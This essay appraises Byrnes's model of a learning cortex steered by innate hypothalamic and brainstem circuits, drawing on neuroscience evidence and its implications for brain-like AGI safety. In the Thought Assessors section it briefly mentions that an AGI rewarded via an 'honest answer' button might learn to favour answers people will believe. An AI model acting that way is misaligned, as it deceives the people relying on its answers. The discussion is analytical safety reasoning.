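A rough calculation shows that the human genome is far too small to list the connections of the cerebellum's granule cells. Suppose each cell takes four inputs, each picked from 100 nearby fibres. Specifying one pick takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, so four picks take 26.6 bits. For 50 billion cells, this comes to 1.33 trillion bits, or about 166 gigabytes. If it doesn't matter which input is which, there are 3,921,225 possible sets of four. Choosing one of them takes 21.9 bits, which lowers the total to 137 gigabytes. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte, including the information needed to build the rest of the body.

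The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed numbers. With only two inputs per cell and ten fibres to choose from, the total would still be 34 gigabytes.

These totals apply only to a plan that lists each connection separately. A rule such as "connect to the four nearest fibres" would fit on one line. A genome of a few billion bits can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible wiring diagrams, but it only has to produce one that works.

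*On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex* (Ringach, 2007) proposes such a rule for the edge detectors. Retinal cells of different types form a mosaic, in which a cell that responds to light may sit beside one that responds to dark. A cortical neuron that takes input from a few neighbouring cells will often have a light patch next to a dark patch, so it will respond best to an edge along the boundary between them. Ringach's model reproduces several features of real orientation maps using only the layout of the mosaic and a simple statistical rule for connecting it to the cortex. If the model is right, the first edge detectors can form without learning or a detailed genetic plan.

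Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that most of what animals do comes from wiring they are born with, and that this wiring also lets them learn quickly. The genome is too small to list the connections, so it can hold only rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this compression a genomic bottleneck. On this view, evolution resembles the long training that engineers give a network before they adapt it to a particular task, and an animal's own learning resembles the short adaptation afterwards.

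In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Zador and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether a small genome could encode innate ability. A small network, representing the genome, generated the connections of a much larger one. Even with the connections compressed by several orders of magnitude, the large network could perform some tasks nearly as well before training as a fully trained network. A small genome is therefore compatible with considerable innate ability, at least when that ability is regular enough for a rule to capture.

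Byrnes reasonably objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in how much they learn. A spider's web or a newborn foal's first steps show that evolution can wire a nervous system for complex behaviour, but not that it wires the cortex this way. Still, Zador's argument about the genomic bottleneck isn't limited to the brainstem. If rules for growth can wire the zebrafish's tectum, Byrnes needs a further reason to think that they don't also wire the cortex.

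### Random wiring and a uniform cortex

His reason is that some wiring is random in a way evolution can't easily exploit. He illustrates this with a restaurant chain that wants to predict the sales of a new branch. The obvious approach is to train a network on local figures such as unemployment and grocery prices. Alternatively, the chain could first combine these figures at random in thousands of ways, then train only the layer that reads the combinations. Some combinations will be useful by chance, and the trained layer can learn to rely on those and ignore the rest. Neuroscientists call this kind of expansion "pattern separation".

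A brain might use a fixed random layer because one layer of synapses is easy to train and several are hard, since corrections then have to travel back through the earlier layers. The random layer provides some of the benefit of a second trained layer without this difficulty. However, the next layer can do nothing useful until it learns.

The clearest case of random wiring is the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fruit fly's brain. Its Kenyon cells are the ones whose wiring differs between genetically identical flies. The wiring is partly random, since some inputs are more likely to mix than others. Byrnes claims only that each cell in a small cluster gets a random selection of the nearby inputs. He thinks the same is true of granule cells in the cerebellum, in part of the hippocampus and in layer 4 of many cortical areas, where signals from the senses arrive.

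Jan's doubts concerned layer 4. Neighbouring cells in this layer respond to similar things because the sensory areas of cortex contain orderly maps. These maps are much alike in species that diverged up to 64 million years ago. Even if each connection to the next layer were random, it would come from one of several similar cells, and evolved circuits could depend on that similarity. Jan added that the connections from layer 4 aren't random, since they favour particular parts of the receiving cells.

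Results from mice give Byrnes some support in a neighbouring part of the circuit. Ko and colleagues recorded neurons' preferences in the living animal, then removed the tissue and tested which of the same neurons were connected. In mice whose eyes had just opened, 58 of 353 possible connections existed, and neurons with similar preferences were no more likely to be connected than others. A week or so later, neurons that preferred similar angles had become more likely to connect. In the mice kept in the dark, such neurons were more than twice as likely to connect as neurons that preferred perpendicular angles. These connections seem to have started out random with respect to orientation and become organised afterwards. The retina remains active in the dark, and Ko and colleagues suggest that this activity could have guided the change. However, they tested connections within the upper layers,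 while Byrnes and Jan were arguing about connections from layer 4.

Byrnes's other reason for thinking that the cortex learns from scratch is cortical uniformity, the single algorithm that he thinks the whole cortex shares. Areas of cortex differ in thickness and have anywhere from three layers to more than six, but the transitions between types are gradual. Byrnes argues that an algorithm can't be turned into an unrelated one through small steps that each leave something that works, but that the settings of a single algorithm can be changed this way. He says he can't see how a uniform cortex could do things as different as vision and planning without learning from scratch.

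Zador's view suggests that evolution could have given two areas of cortex the same design and learning rule but different initial wiring, much as engineers can start two identical networks from different trained weights. The cortex's uniformity is therefore evidence about the algorithm its areas share, but leaves open whether they start from the same state. A better test is to send an area the wrong input and see how well it performs. Barabási and colleagues mention ferrets in which surgeons removed the auditory cortex's usual relay in the thalamus, and fibres carrying visual signals grew into the auditory cortex instead. An area with a detailed innate plan for hearing ought to make poor use of those signals, whereas its number of layers reveals less about whether it has such a plan.

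### A faster start, or innate aims?

The difficulty forecast depends on what the prewiring contains. Artificial networks that start from random weights routinely learn edge detectors when trained on images, so engineers wouldn't need to copy the ferret's. Jan came to agree, writing that a program without evolution's shortcuts might take somewhat longer to train but the shortcuts were probably not strictly necessary.

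Zador's view is a bigger problem for the forecast. If people learn from few examples because evolution gave the cortex a good starting state, an engineer who copied only the learning rule would get a much slower learner. The missing part would have to come from the genome's growth rules, which nobody can yet read, or from a great deal of extra training. The genome's small size limits how much could be missing, because whatever evolution put into the cortex fits in less than a gigabyte. An adult brain learns far more than that if its synapses store even a small fraction of a bit each. But the evolved part could still take a very long time to decipher.

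Prewiring is a weaker objection to the reward argument, because an edge detector isn't an aim. A cortex can tell vertical from horizontal without favouring either. Prewiring would affect the argument only if it gave the genome a way to identify a concept inside the learner, and Ringach's rule doesn't provide one. The rule ensures that some neurons will respond most strongly to vertical edges, but which ones they are depends on accidents of the retinal mosaic. The genome therefore can't attach a reward to those neurons, just as it couldn't if the animal had learned to detect vertical edges.

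If particular genes marked the neurons for a concept such as "snake" or "my child" and linked them to an action, some of the animal's aims would be part of the learner from the start. Two learners with the same reward function and the same experiences could then want different things. None of the experiments on the visual cortex shows this. Such wiring might help programmers, because it would give them a concept whose location they knew in advance, which they lack according to the reward argument.

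The proposal to copy human social drives is the most vulnerable to a discovery that some concepts are innate to the cortex. Byrnes expects researchers to find the innate part of compassion in the hypothalamus and brainstem, with the cortex supplying learned concepts of other people. If evolution also built some of those concepts into the cortex, a copy of the steering circuits attached to a randomly initialized learner might not produce compassion, even with all the right rewards. Experiments on stripes can't settle this. Researchers would have to test whether the cortex has any innate, genetically marked response to other people or animals, and whether the social drives depend on it.

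## What "steering" claims, and at which level

Byrnes defines the Steering Subsystem as the part of the brain that doesn't learn from scratch, but he named it after one of its jobs, sending training signals to the learner. It also produces some behaviour without the learner. So "steering" covers being innate, supplying training signals and producing behaviour directly. A circuit can have any of these properties without the others.

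Hunger has all three. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes an innate rule that takes effect when an animal is undernourished. The animal feels hungry, and its cortex starts to receive rewards for getting food. Its fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain also fall, and these changes require no learning.

The knee jerk is innate and moves the leg, but it doesn't train anything. A signal travels from the stretched muscle to the spinal cord and straight back. Goosebumps are less clear-cut because, in Byrnes's model, the command that raises the hairs also goes to a circuit in the learner, which uses it to learn when goosebumps are coming. An animal without this connection would still get goosebumps in the cold, but would never learn to anticipate them.

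Some of the oldest evidence about the hypothalamus concerns only its direct effect on behaviour. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* describes knife cuts that Bard made in cats' brains in the 1920s. Cats hissed and struck out with their paws unprovoked when he disconnected the forebrain but left the hypothalamus connected to the lower brain, but not when he cut behind the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus can therefore help to produce rage without the cortex. These experiments couldn't show whether it also trains the cortex, because the surgery had separated the two.

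### A learned standard in the songbird

Songbirds have a training signal that isn't wholly innate. As Marblestone explains in Asterisk, a young bird listens to an older tutor, stores a template of the tutor's song, and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the template or further from it, and this signal trains the circuits that produce the song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the performance stays as it is.

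The bird's tendency to copy a tutor is innate, but the standard it applies depends on which tutor it heard. This differs from Byrnes's imaginary bird, whose brainstem could judge a song from birth. Marblestone suggests that the real bird first learns to evaluate how well its song matches the tutor's, then uses that evaluation to train its singing. The learner thus helps generate its own rewards, much as a learned reward model supplies rewards in AI training.

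### Innate circuits that change with experience

Byrnes's standard example of an innate circuit with an adjustable setting is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that in effect counts won fights. In *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* (2020), Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues gave 138 male mice an intruder to fight on each of five days. Most became more aggressive and stayed that way for as long as three months, the longest period tested. About 23 per cent remained unaggressive.

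In the mice that became aggressive, synapses from part of the amygdala onto attack neurons in the hypothalamus grew stronger. When the researchers used light to strengthen these synapses, the fights had a greater effect on later aggression, and weakening them reduced the effect. Testosterone made the unaggressive mice respond to the training like the others.

The comparison with a counter is too simple. The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* reports that Dayu Lin and colleagues compared mice after one, five and ten days of winning. After five days, the attack neurons had extra spines, the small outgrowths that receive signals from other neurons. After ten days, the number of spines was back to normal, but more of them had a large, stable mushroom shape. These mice were quick to attack strangers, and a week alone didn't calm them. *Potentiation of divergent medial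 amygdala pathways* (2020) found that one pathway controls how long attacks last and another controls how often they happen, so a single number can't describe the change. The hypothalamus may not be the only region involved. *Serotonin Signals Overcome Loser Mentality in Drosophila* mentions earlier work that traced the effect of winning to a circuit between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex.

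Still, the mice could attack before they had won anything. Winning changed how quickly, how often and for how long they attacked. Stagkourakis and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that innate and learned behaviour depend on separate brain structures. It does refute the view that innate circuits never change, but Byrnes doesn't hold that view.

Salt appetite depends on both current and past sodium shortages. Mice normally like weak salt solutions and avoid strong ones, but prefer strong ones when they are short of sodium. *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons* attributes this to two groups of neurons, one that makes sodium more attractive and another that makes strong salt less unpleasant. This response to a current shortage involves no learning. In rats, however, repeated shortages also increase salt appetite during later ones. *Water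 deprivation-partial rehydration induces sensitization of sodium appetite* links the increase to altered gene activity in the hypothalamus. Byrnes reads this as an innate rule that raises the baseline appetite after repeated shortages. Altered gene activity is weaker evidence for a particular circuit than the synaptic recordings in mice, but such a rule could again work with very few adjustable numbers.

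The superior colliculus contains one map for sights, one for sounds and one for eye movements, and the animal can look straight at a flash or a noise only if the three line up. If the animal wears prism glasses, which shift the visual image, the colliculus can correct for the shift. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes guesses that whenever the eyes land off target, the error moves a map slightly. He suggests that eight numbers might be enough to align the maps, because if one map serves as the reference, each of the other two needs a scale and an offset both horizontally and vertically. He admits that he doesn't know the details. If he is right, the colliculus trains itself with a signal it produces, so even supplying a training signal doesn't always mean steering a separate learner.

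*Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex* (2017) is a harder case for Byrnes. It reports recordings from the same part of the hypothalamus that controls attack. In inexperienced male mice, males and females activated overlapping groups of neurons. The groups separated as the mice gained social and sexual experience, but not if they could only investigate other mice without mounting or attacking them. Half an hour of sexual experience with a female was enough to start the separation, and the mice attacked when tested 24 hours later.

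This circuit seems to learn a category, but experience might only have triggered a separation that evolution had already built in, just as any example could set the weight to 2 in the learner with the rule w ← 2. To find out, researchers could check whether the same genetically marked cells come to respond to females in every mouse, and whether the circuit could learn to separate two groups that have nothing to do with sex. If it could learn arbitrary categories, Byrnes would have to move it to the Learning Subsystem or accept that the hypothalamus contains a learner.

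The lateral hypothalamus raises a similar problem. *The cognitive (lateral) hypothalamus* (Sharpe, 2024) reports that this region is critical for learning which cues predict food, and that it opposes learning about irrelevant cues. A steerer could have both effects without storing anything, by sending rewards to a learner elsewhere and lowering its learning rate. But *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2021) found that certain neurons there did not contribute when inexperienced rats learned to fear a tone, but were important for this learning in rats that had previously learned about rewards. This is evidence of learning in the hypothalamus itself only if these neurons had changed, and other parts of the brain may instead have begun to use them differently.

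| Case | Is it innate? | Does it supply a training signal? | Does it produce behaviour directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee jerk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hunger | Yes | Yes, rewards for getting food | Partly; it also changes the body's state |
| Songbird's response to a note | The tendency to copy is, but the standard is learned | Yes, to the song circuits | No |
| Mouse attack circuit | Yes, with settings that change after wins | These experiments didn't test this | Yes |
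| Rat salt appetite | Yes, with an adjustable baseline | Probably, by making salt rewarding | It drives the search for salt |
| Map alignment in the colliculus | Yes, with perhaps eight settings | Yes, but to itself | Yes, it turns the eyes |
| Hypothalamic neurons for male and female | Unclear, because they separate only after experience | These experiments didn't test this | They control mating and fighting |

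Most of the changes in the table affect innateness but not the steering role. A reward function can contain settings that change with experience and still be the rule that trains the learner. For the reward argument, such settings make the programmers' job harder. For example, if the programmers wrote a drive that grew stronger with every success, they would have to foresee what the AGI would be like after a thousand successes.

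### The claim at three levels

At the computational level, the steering claim is that a learner needs a source of aims outside its world model. Suppose an animal's model correctly predicts that going left leads to food and going right leads to a bare wall. If both outcomes have a value of 0, the two plans tie, and a more accurate model wouldn't break the tie. Byrnes writes that MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, would produce random outputs forever if its reward function always returned 0.

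This claim is hard to deny because it doesn't require the source of aims to be innate, to be a separate component, or to provide training. A program can choose chess moves using a formula that a programmer wrote to score positions, without learning anything. Curiosity needs even less separation, since a few lines of code inside the learning algorithm can compute a curiosity reward from the learner's own prediction errors.

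The algorithmic claim is much stronger. In Byrnes's model, the learner gets its aims through particular signals. One of these, which he calls valence, represents how good or bad the current thought is overall. A thought with high valence persists and can lead to action, while one with low valence gives way to another. Other signals alter learning rates or train particular circuits to predict particular reactions. The learner sends its predictions to the steerer. A brain with aims innately wired into its cortex would satisfy the computational claim but not the algorithmic one.

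At the implementational level, the claim is that certain cells carry these signals. Byrnes thinks the prediction circuits are mostly in the striatum and nearby parts of the amygdala. These circuits connect to cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and dopamine neurons carry the training signals back. He admits that the evidence isn't solid, and since 2022 he has revised much of the anatomy but kept the algorithm. Fruit flies at least show that a brain can have many separate training signals. Asterisk reports that they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of the mushroom body.

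### Why the genome can't attach a reaction to a learned concept

Byrnes argues that the steerer can't rely on the learner's senses because the genome can't specify in advance which cortical cells will come to represent a hawk. The genome could connect those cells to the escape circuit only if something distinguished them before the mouse had seen a hawk, such as their position or the genes active in them. A connection from a randomly chosen cell might make the mouse flee from something harmless, such as grass.

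An innate reaction therefore needs an innate detector. Byrnes finds separate processing for the steerer in other senses besides vision. Taste signals go to a nucleus in the brainstem as well as to the cortex, and the steerer seems to receive some smell signals through a separate, obscure pathway. In fruit flies, smell signals reach both the mushroom body and a second region called the lateral horn. The worm *C. elegans* has one smell pathway for learning and another for innate responses. Byrnes thinks this fits his model better than the idea that evolution "pretrains" a single pathway, which experience then modifies, though he says he is no expert on worms. Having two pathways doesn't rule out pretraining, because the learning pathway could still start with some useful wiring.

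The argument is at Marr's algorithmic level, and it fails wherever the learner contains innate, genetically marked concepts. It allows the steerer's detectors to change. Prism glasses can change the colliculus, which is part of the steerer, and some evidence suggests that the colliculus holds learned categories.

The genome may also be able to specify roughly where a concept will be. Signals from the eyes enter the same part of the cortex in every mouse, so the cortex will represent visual patterns somewhere near there. That is too imprecise for a direct connection to a reaction, but it would be precise enough for a circuit that received signals from the whole region and learned which ones mattered.

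### Thought Assessors

Byrnes proposes that the brain's Learning Subsystem has hundreds or thousands of such circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learner and learns to predict one output of the Steering Subsystem a fraction of a second in advance. These outputs include crying, goosebumps and the release of digestive enzymes.

In the simplest version, the prediction p is a weighted sum of those signals. After each prediction, the weight w on a signal c changes according to

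w ← w + α(s − p)c

where s is what the Steering Subsystem actually did. Suppose c is 1 whenever a person is thinking of getting lunch, the weight starts at 0 and α is 0.5. At the first lunch, an innate circuit detects food in the mouth and orders enzymes, so s is 1 and w rises to 0.5. After the second lunch w is 0.75, and after the third it is 0.875. The person was already thinking of lunch on the bus to the restaurant, so from then on the circuit also predicts enzymes on the bus. The body can start to make them before any food arrives.

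Evolution only had to supply the innate food detector and the connections between the predictor and the enzyme circuit. The predictor learned which neurons represent lunch. Marblestone applies the same idea to embarrassment. Nothing in the hypothalamus represents a scientist whose work one admires, but a circuit that has learned to predict shame can respond to that concept.

On the bus there is no food to confirm the prediction. Byrnes suggests that the Steering Subsystem then copies the prediction and uses it as s. The error s − p is therefore 0, so the weight doesn't change and enzyme release continues. The innate circuit overrides the prediction only when it has information of its own. If food arrives and there are too few enzymes, it triggers the release of more. If it has been triggering enzyme release for a long time and no food has come, it stops, and the weight falls.

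Byrnes finds an example of an override in a story by the therapist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and his drama teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. It vanished suddenly after about 15 minutes and never came back. On Byrnes's account, an innate circuit cut off a fear response that had gone on too long, and this retrained the circuits that had predicted fear. The story fits the model, but it is one man's memory, and it could also describe a gradual process that Burns noticed only at the end.

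The Thought Assessor that matters most for motivation predicts valence. A person who feels cold may climb the stairs to get a sweater. Nothing pleasant happens for half a minute, but the person keeps climbing because the predicted valence of getting the sweater is good and the Steering Subsystem copies that prediction. When a reader asked whether all the information that guides thought at such times comes from the learner, Byrnes replied that it basically does. So in his model, the signal that trains and directs the learner is often itself learned. The innate overrides are still essential, because without them every prediction would match its own copy and a predictor could settle on any value.

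The Steering Subsystem can also use one learned prediction to override another. In what Byrnes calls the Dead Sea Salt Experiment, rats have learned that a cue means an unpleasantly salty taste, so one Thought Assessor predicts bad valence and another predicts the taste of salt. When the rats become short of salt, the Steering Subsystem combines the salt prediction with the state of the body and makes the valence good. If the rats had only a single predictor of good and bad, they would have to taste the salt again before they wanted it.

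Thought Assessors affect the reward argument's premise that programmers can't refer to a concept the AGI will learn. A programmer could write a simple detector and let a predictor find the learned concept that best predicts the detector's output, but that concept may not be the one the programmer meant. If the detector responds to a person pressing an "honest answer" button, the predictor may come to respond to answers that people will believe. Programmers could thus use Thought Assessors to give an AGI aims that involve learned concepts, but they would still need a detector that picked out the right ones.

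### Hawkins and the cortex's own aims

Hawkins and Byrnes agree about where hunger comes from but disagree about the source of people's better motives. In passages that *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* quotes, Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". But he also identifies "we" with a model in the neocortex that can imagine a better future and is trapped in a body largely controlled by the old brain, which he calls an "ignorant brute".

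Byrnes points out that these statements conflict. If we are a model without goals, we can't want a better future. He thinks people identify with some of their motives and not others, and that Hawkins has mistaken this difference for one between two parts of the brain. In Byrnes's view, all motives ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. When someone goes on hunger strike for freedom, innate drives support both fasting and eating. The desire for freedom has an advantage because people associate thoughts about themselves with how they would look to others, so pride can add to the motivation to keep fasting but not to the motivation to eat.

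Byrnes supports this with an argument from reasons. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you will ask why, and "because they don't have any in them" won't satisfy you. Sooner or later the answers have to reach something that you find good or bad in itself. Byrnes argues that the chain of reasons must end in an innate drive, and that this is why a hunger striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes.

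The argument shows that the chain has to end, but not that it has to end in something innate. It could end in a learned value that the person now holds for its own sake. Whether such a value can last depends on the algorithm. In the temporal-difference example, if the juice stops coming, each visit multiplies the learned value by 0.9, so a value of 1 falls below 0.1 after 22 visits. In Byrnes's model, a learned value can stay unchanged as long as no override contradicts it, so someone could keep caring about freedom long after any innate reward had stopped supporting it. The claim that all motives come from the steerer would then be true only of how they originated, since the motive itself is now in the learner.

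Researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus for parenting and seeking company, as well as for aggression. This counts against the part of Hawkins's picture that treats the old brain as just a source of brutish urges. Nobody has found a circuit that explains why people fast for freedom. Byrnes's account of pride is a hypothesis about how such a motive could arise, and it would be hard to test in mice.

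If Hawkins is right that the cortex has aims of its own, the Steering Subsystem isn't the only part that steers. The computational claim would still hold, because those aims would have to come from something other than the cortex's predictions, but the reward argument would cover only some of an AGI's aims. Cortical aims would also weaken Hawkins's argument that a machine cortex would be as harmless as a map on a table, because engineers who copied the cortex might also copy its aims without knowing what they were.

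### Values people learn from one another

Culture is another reason to doubt that motives come from an innate steerer. Cultural differences show that people learn what to value, but not whether they need innate reactions to learn it. One person enjoys eating insects, and another, raised elsewhere, finds the thought revolting. No gene specifies the difference, but the revulsion may be an innate reaction with a learned trigger, which is what Thought Assessors would produce. Such examples don't weaken the reward argument, since Byrnes already expects an AGI's aims to involve concepts that its programmers never wrote.

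Parents and teachers can have a large influence, through praise and punishment, on which behaviour brings a child rewards, but the child's brain still needs a rule for scoring what they do. Praise works as a reward only if the brain already treats it as good, or has learned to through some earlier reward.

Imitation without reward would be a stronger objection, because it would make steering unnecessary wherever it occurred. If children could directly copy what they see others do, they might pick up aims the way a language model picks up human habits. The best-known evidence that humans are born able to imitate is that newborns seem to stick out their tongues when an adult does, but researchers have argued about this for decades. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* describes a rival explanation, that babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting,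 since flashing lights and bursts of music have the same effect. Older children certainly imitate, but they may do so because resembling people they admire is rewarding. If some of their imitation needs no reward, a brain-like AGI with the same ability could acquire aims from the people around it that its reward function had never favoured, and the reward argument would apply only to its other aims.

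## Where in the brain the two subsystems are said to lie

Byrnes's account of motivation would be the same if the learner were at the back of the skull and the steerer at the front. But he also says where they are, and biologists can check that claim region by region. This is his current map, from *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*:

| Region | Where Byrnes puts it | Doubts |
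|---|---|---|
| Cortex, including the hippocampus | Learning Subsystem | He allows for small exceptions |
| Striatum | Learning Subsystem | He allows for small exceptions |
| Cerebellum | Learning Subsystem | He allows for small exceptions |
| Amygdala | Learning Subsystem, partly with the cortex and partly with the striatum | Anatomists dispute where its extension belongs |
| Olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose | With the cortex, because of how it forms in the embryo | It may work more like part of the thalamus |
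| Thalamus | Not wholly in either | It helps to run the cortex's learning algorithm but also does other things |
| Pallidum, next to the striatum | Partly in the Steering Subsystem | The rest could go either way |
| Habenula and pineal gland, two small structures near the thalamus | Steering Subsystem | He says only that he thinks so |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Steering Subsystem | He is sure of these |

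The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. These rounded figures add up to 90 per cent, so Byrnes's "more than 90%" is right only if the exact total is slightly higher. Volume is a poor guide to the number of cells, since the cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons.

### The revision of July 2024

In 2022 Byrnes wrote that the whole telencephalon learns from scratch. The neuroanatomist Larry Swanson divides the telencephalon into the cortex, the striatum and the pallidum, which form separately in the embryo. In July 2024 Byrnes kept the cortex and striatum in the Learning Subsystem but removed the pallidum, because he had come to see parts of it as an extension of a brainstem system. He says that how to classify the rest of the pallidum depends on where one draws the boundary of a learning algorithm.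 He also removed the thalamus, to avoid claiming too much. His figure for the Learning Subsystem's share of the brain fell from 96% to "more than 90%".

In 2020, *My computational framework for the brain* listed the amygdala in the steerer, along with the brainstem and hypothalamus, but Byrnes later moved it to the learner.

He didn't change the argument about AGI safety in the same post. This is some evidence that the argument doesn't depend on anatomy, though he may have overlooked a consequence. A better reason to think so is that none of the reward argument's premises mentions a brain region.

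The revision slightly affects the other two inferences. If the thalamus contains innate circuits that intelligence needs, engineers have more to reverse-engineer than the difficulty forecast included. Someone looking for the source of a social drive should now search the pallidum, which they had reason to skip under the old map.

Byrnes's claim about the cortex can be proved wrong, because he can't reassign the cortex without giving up the model. The edge detectors that form there without activity already count against the strict version of the claim. A critic could fairly object that his claims about the small regions can't be proved wrong, because he can reassign any that turn out to have innate abilities. He allows for exceptions, and his decision about the pallidum rested partly on where he chose to draw a boundary.

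Byrnes says that most of his confidence comes from using the hypothesis to explain facts about the brain and mind. He argues that if such restrictive assumptions were false, they would soon have led him to a dead end. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, but a dead end is less likely if he can change which brain regions he assigns to each subsystem along the way.

### What newborns do without their cortex

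If the learning regions are useless at first, anything useful that a newborn does without having learned it must come from the rest of the brain. In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the brainstem produces all of a newborn's movements, and that the human cortex begins to control movement only at three to six months.

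Some of the cited evidence comes from experiments that stimulate an animal's motor cortex with weak currents. In kittens less than 60 days old, only 5 per cent of the sites stimulated produced movement. By 81 to 90 days, several weeks after weaning, the figure was about 67 per cent, as in adult cats. The superior colliculus works much earlier. Stimulating it in two-day-old kittens moved their eyes, limbs, necks and whiskers.

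Researchers can't do this to human babies, but strokes provide similar evidence. A stroke in an adult's cortex often causes immediate paralysis. A similar stroke around the time of birth typically causes no detectable problem with movement until the child is at least six months old.

Well before this, the nerve fibres from the cortex reach the neck section of the spinal cord, by 24 weeks after conception, and magnetic stimulation of a newborn's motor cortex can produce movement. Blumberg and Adolph answer that a working connection doesn't prove that the baby uses it. In rats, the fibres are in place within days of birth, at least three weeks before the motor cortex controls anything.

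Until then, the motor cortex behaves like a sensory area. When eight-day-old rats sleep, their brainstems produce hundreds of thousands of twitches a day, and the sensation from each twitch activates the motor cortex. Even at 20 days, neurons there fire only after a movement begins. The map of the body that forms from these sensations lines up with the later map for controlling movement. This looks like a learner gathering data before it acts. Because these rats' twitches come from the brainstem, they don't fit Byrnes's suggestion, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, that an untrained learner's random outputs might make an animal twitch.

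However, the evidence supports Byrnes less than he thinks. A cortex that can't yet move the body to produce useful behaviour could still hold innate ideas about numbers or people, which would have no effect until the connections mature. Blumberg and Adolph argue against the theory of "core knowledge", which holds that infants already have some of the same basic knowledge as adults. They show that a newborn's movements are poor evidence for such knowledge in the cortex, but not that the cortex lacks it.

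Two groups of researchers published replies to Blumberg and Adolph. One reply was *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults* (Liu, Raz and colleagues, 2023). The critics propose instead that the cortex influences behaviour weakly from the start and that this influence gradually grows. In their answer, *Infant action and cognition* (2023), Blumberg and Adolph separate the question of which brain regions support early cognition from whether infants and adults represent things like number and morality in the same way.

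Byrnes could still be right if the cortex weakly influences a newborn's behaviour, because the influence could be random or the cortex could have learned something useful in the womb. He would be wrong only if the cortex improved the newborn's behaviour before it had learned anything. That would have the same consequences for AGI as any other innate content in the cortex, mainly weakening the forecast of how difficult AGI will be to build and making human social drives harder to copy.

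### Counting types of cell

In December 2023, two groups published atlases of the mouse brain that sorted cells into types by which genes were active in them. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, examined 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 locations and found 4,998 types, 97 per cent of them neurons. To compare regions, they counted how many types it took to account for 95 per cent of the mapped points in each structure. The midbrain had the most, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem.

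In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found 5,322 cell types and much the same pattern. They sampled far more cells from the cortex than from the hypothalamus or brainstem, so the pattern isn't just a result of sampling some regions more heavily.

A general-purpose learner can consist of many copies of a few parts, but special-purpose circuits need different parts for different jobs. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko report that the number of cell types rises more slowly than the number of neurons across the learning regions, and faster across the steering regions. Marblestone cites this kind of finding in Asterisk as support for Byrnes. Byrnes helped Chen and Macosko during the writing, so their interpretation isn't independent of his, but the data from Yao and colleagues are independent.

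The atlases also fit Byrnes's argument that the genome can attach an innate reaction only to cells it can identify in advance. Active genes could identify many small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but different areas of cortex mostly contain the same cell types.

But a count of cell types doesn't measure how much a region learns. A region with few types could still have useful innate wiring, as the visual cortex would if Ringach's simple rule produced its first edge detectors. The mice were also adults, so marks that guided wiring in the embryo could have disappeared.

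Yao and colleagues found more cell types in a single area of cortex than in many of the small cell groups of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The hypothalamus and brainstem have high totals because they contain so many different groups. Chen and Macosko describe the cell types there as "highly discrete", whereas Yao and colleagues found them more alike than the types in the cortex or cerebellum.

The results are mixed for the regions that Byrnes moved in 2024. Yao and colleagues group the lower part of the pallidum with the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supports his revision. They group the thalamus with the cortex and cerebellum, but Chen and Macosko list it among the regions with the most cell types. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* describes a human brain atlas in which an unusually varied class of neurons was most common in the midbrain,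 thalamus and hindbrain. Leaving the thalamus undecided therefore seems sensible.

If the standard interpretation is right, it supports the difficulty forecast, because engineers would have only a few kinds of part to understand in the learner. Copying human social drives would be hard, however, because engineers would have to find the relevant circuits among thousands of cell types. Chen and Macosko warn that understanding one steering circuit may not help much with the next.

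### The triune brain

Byrnes admits that his Steering Subsystem closely resembles the reptilian brain in MacLean's triune brain model. Critics of that model have mainly attacked its account of evolution. Byrnes takes his evidence against that account from a 2019 paper by Paul Cisek, and Chen and Macosko cite a 2020 critique by Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*.

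This criticism doesn't apply to Byrnes, who doesn't claim that either subsystem is older. His boundary also splits MacLean's layers. MacLean put the brainstem and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, in the reptilian layer, and put the hypothalamus in the limbic system with the hippocampus and amygdala. Byrnes separates the striatum from the brainstem, and the hypothalamus from the hippocampus and amygdala.

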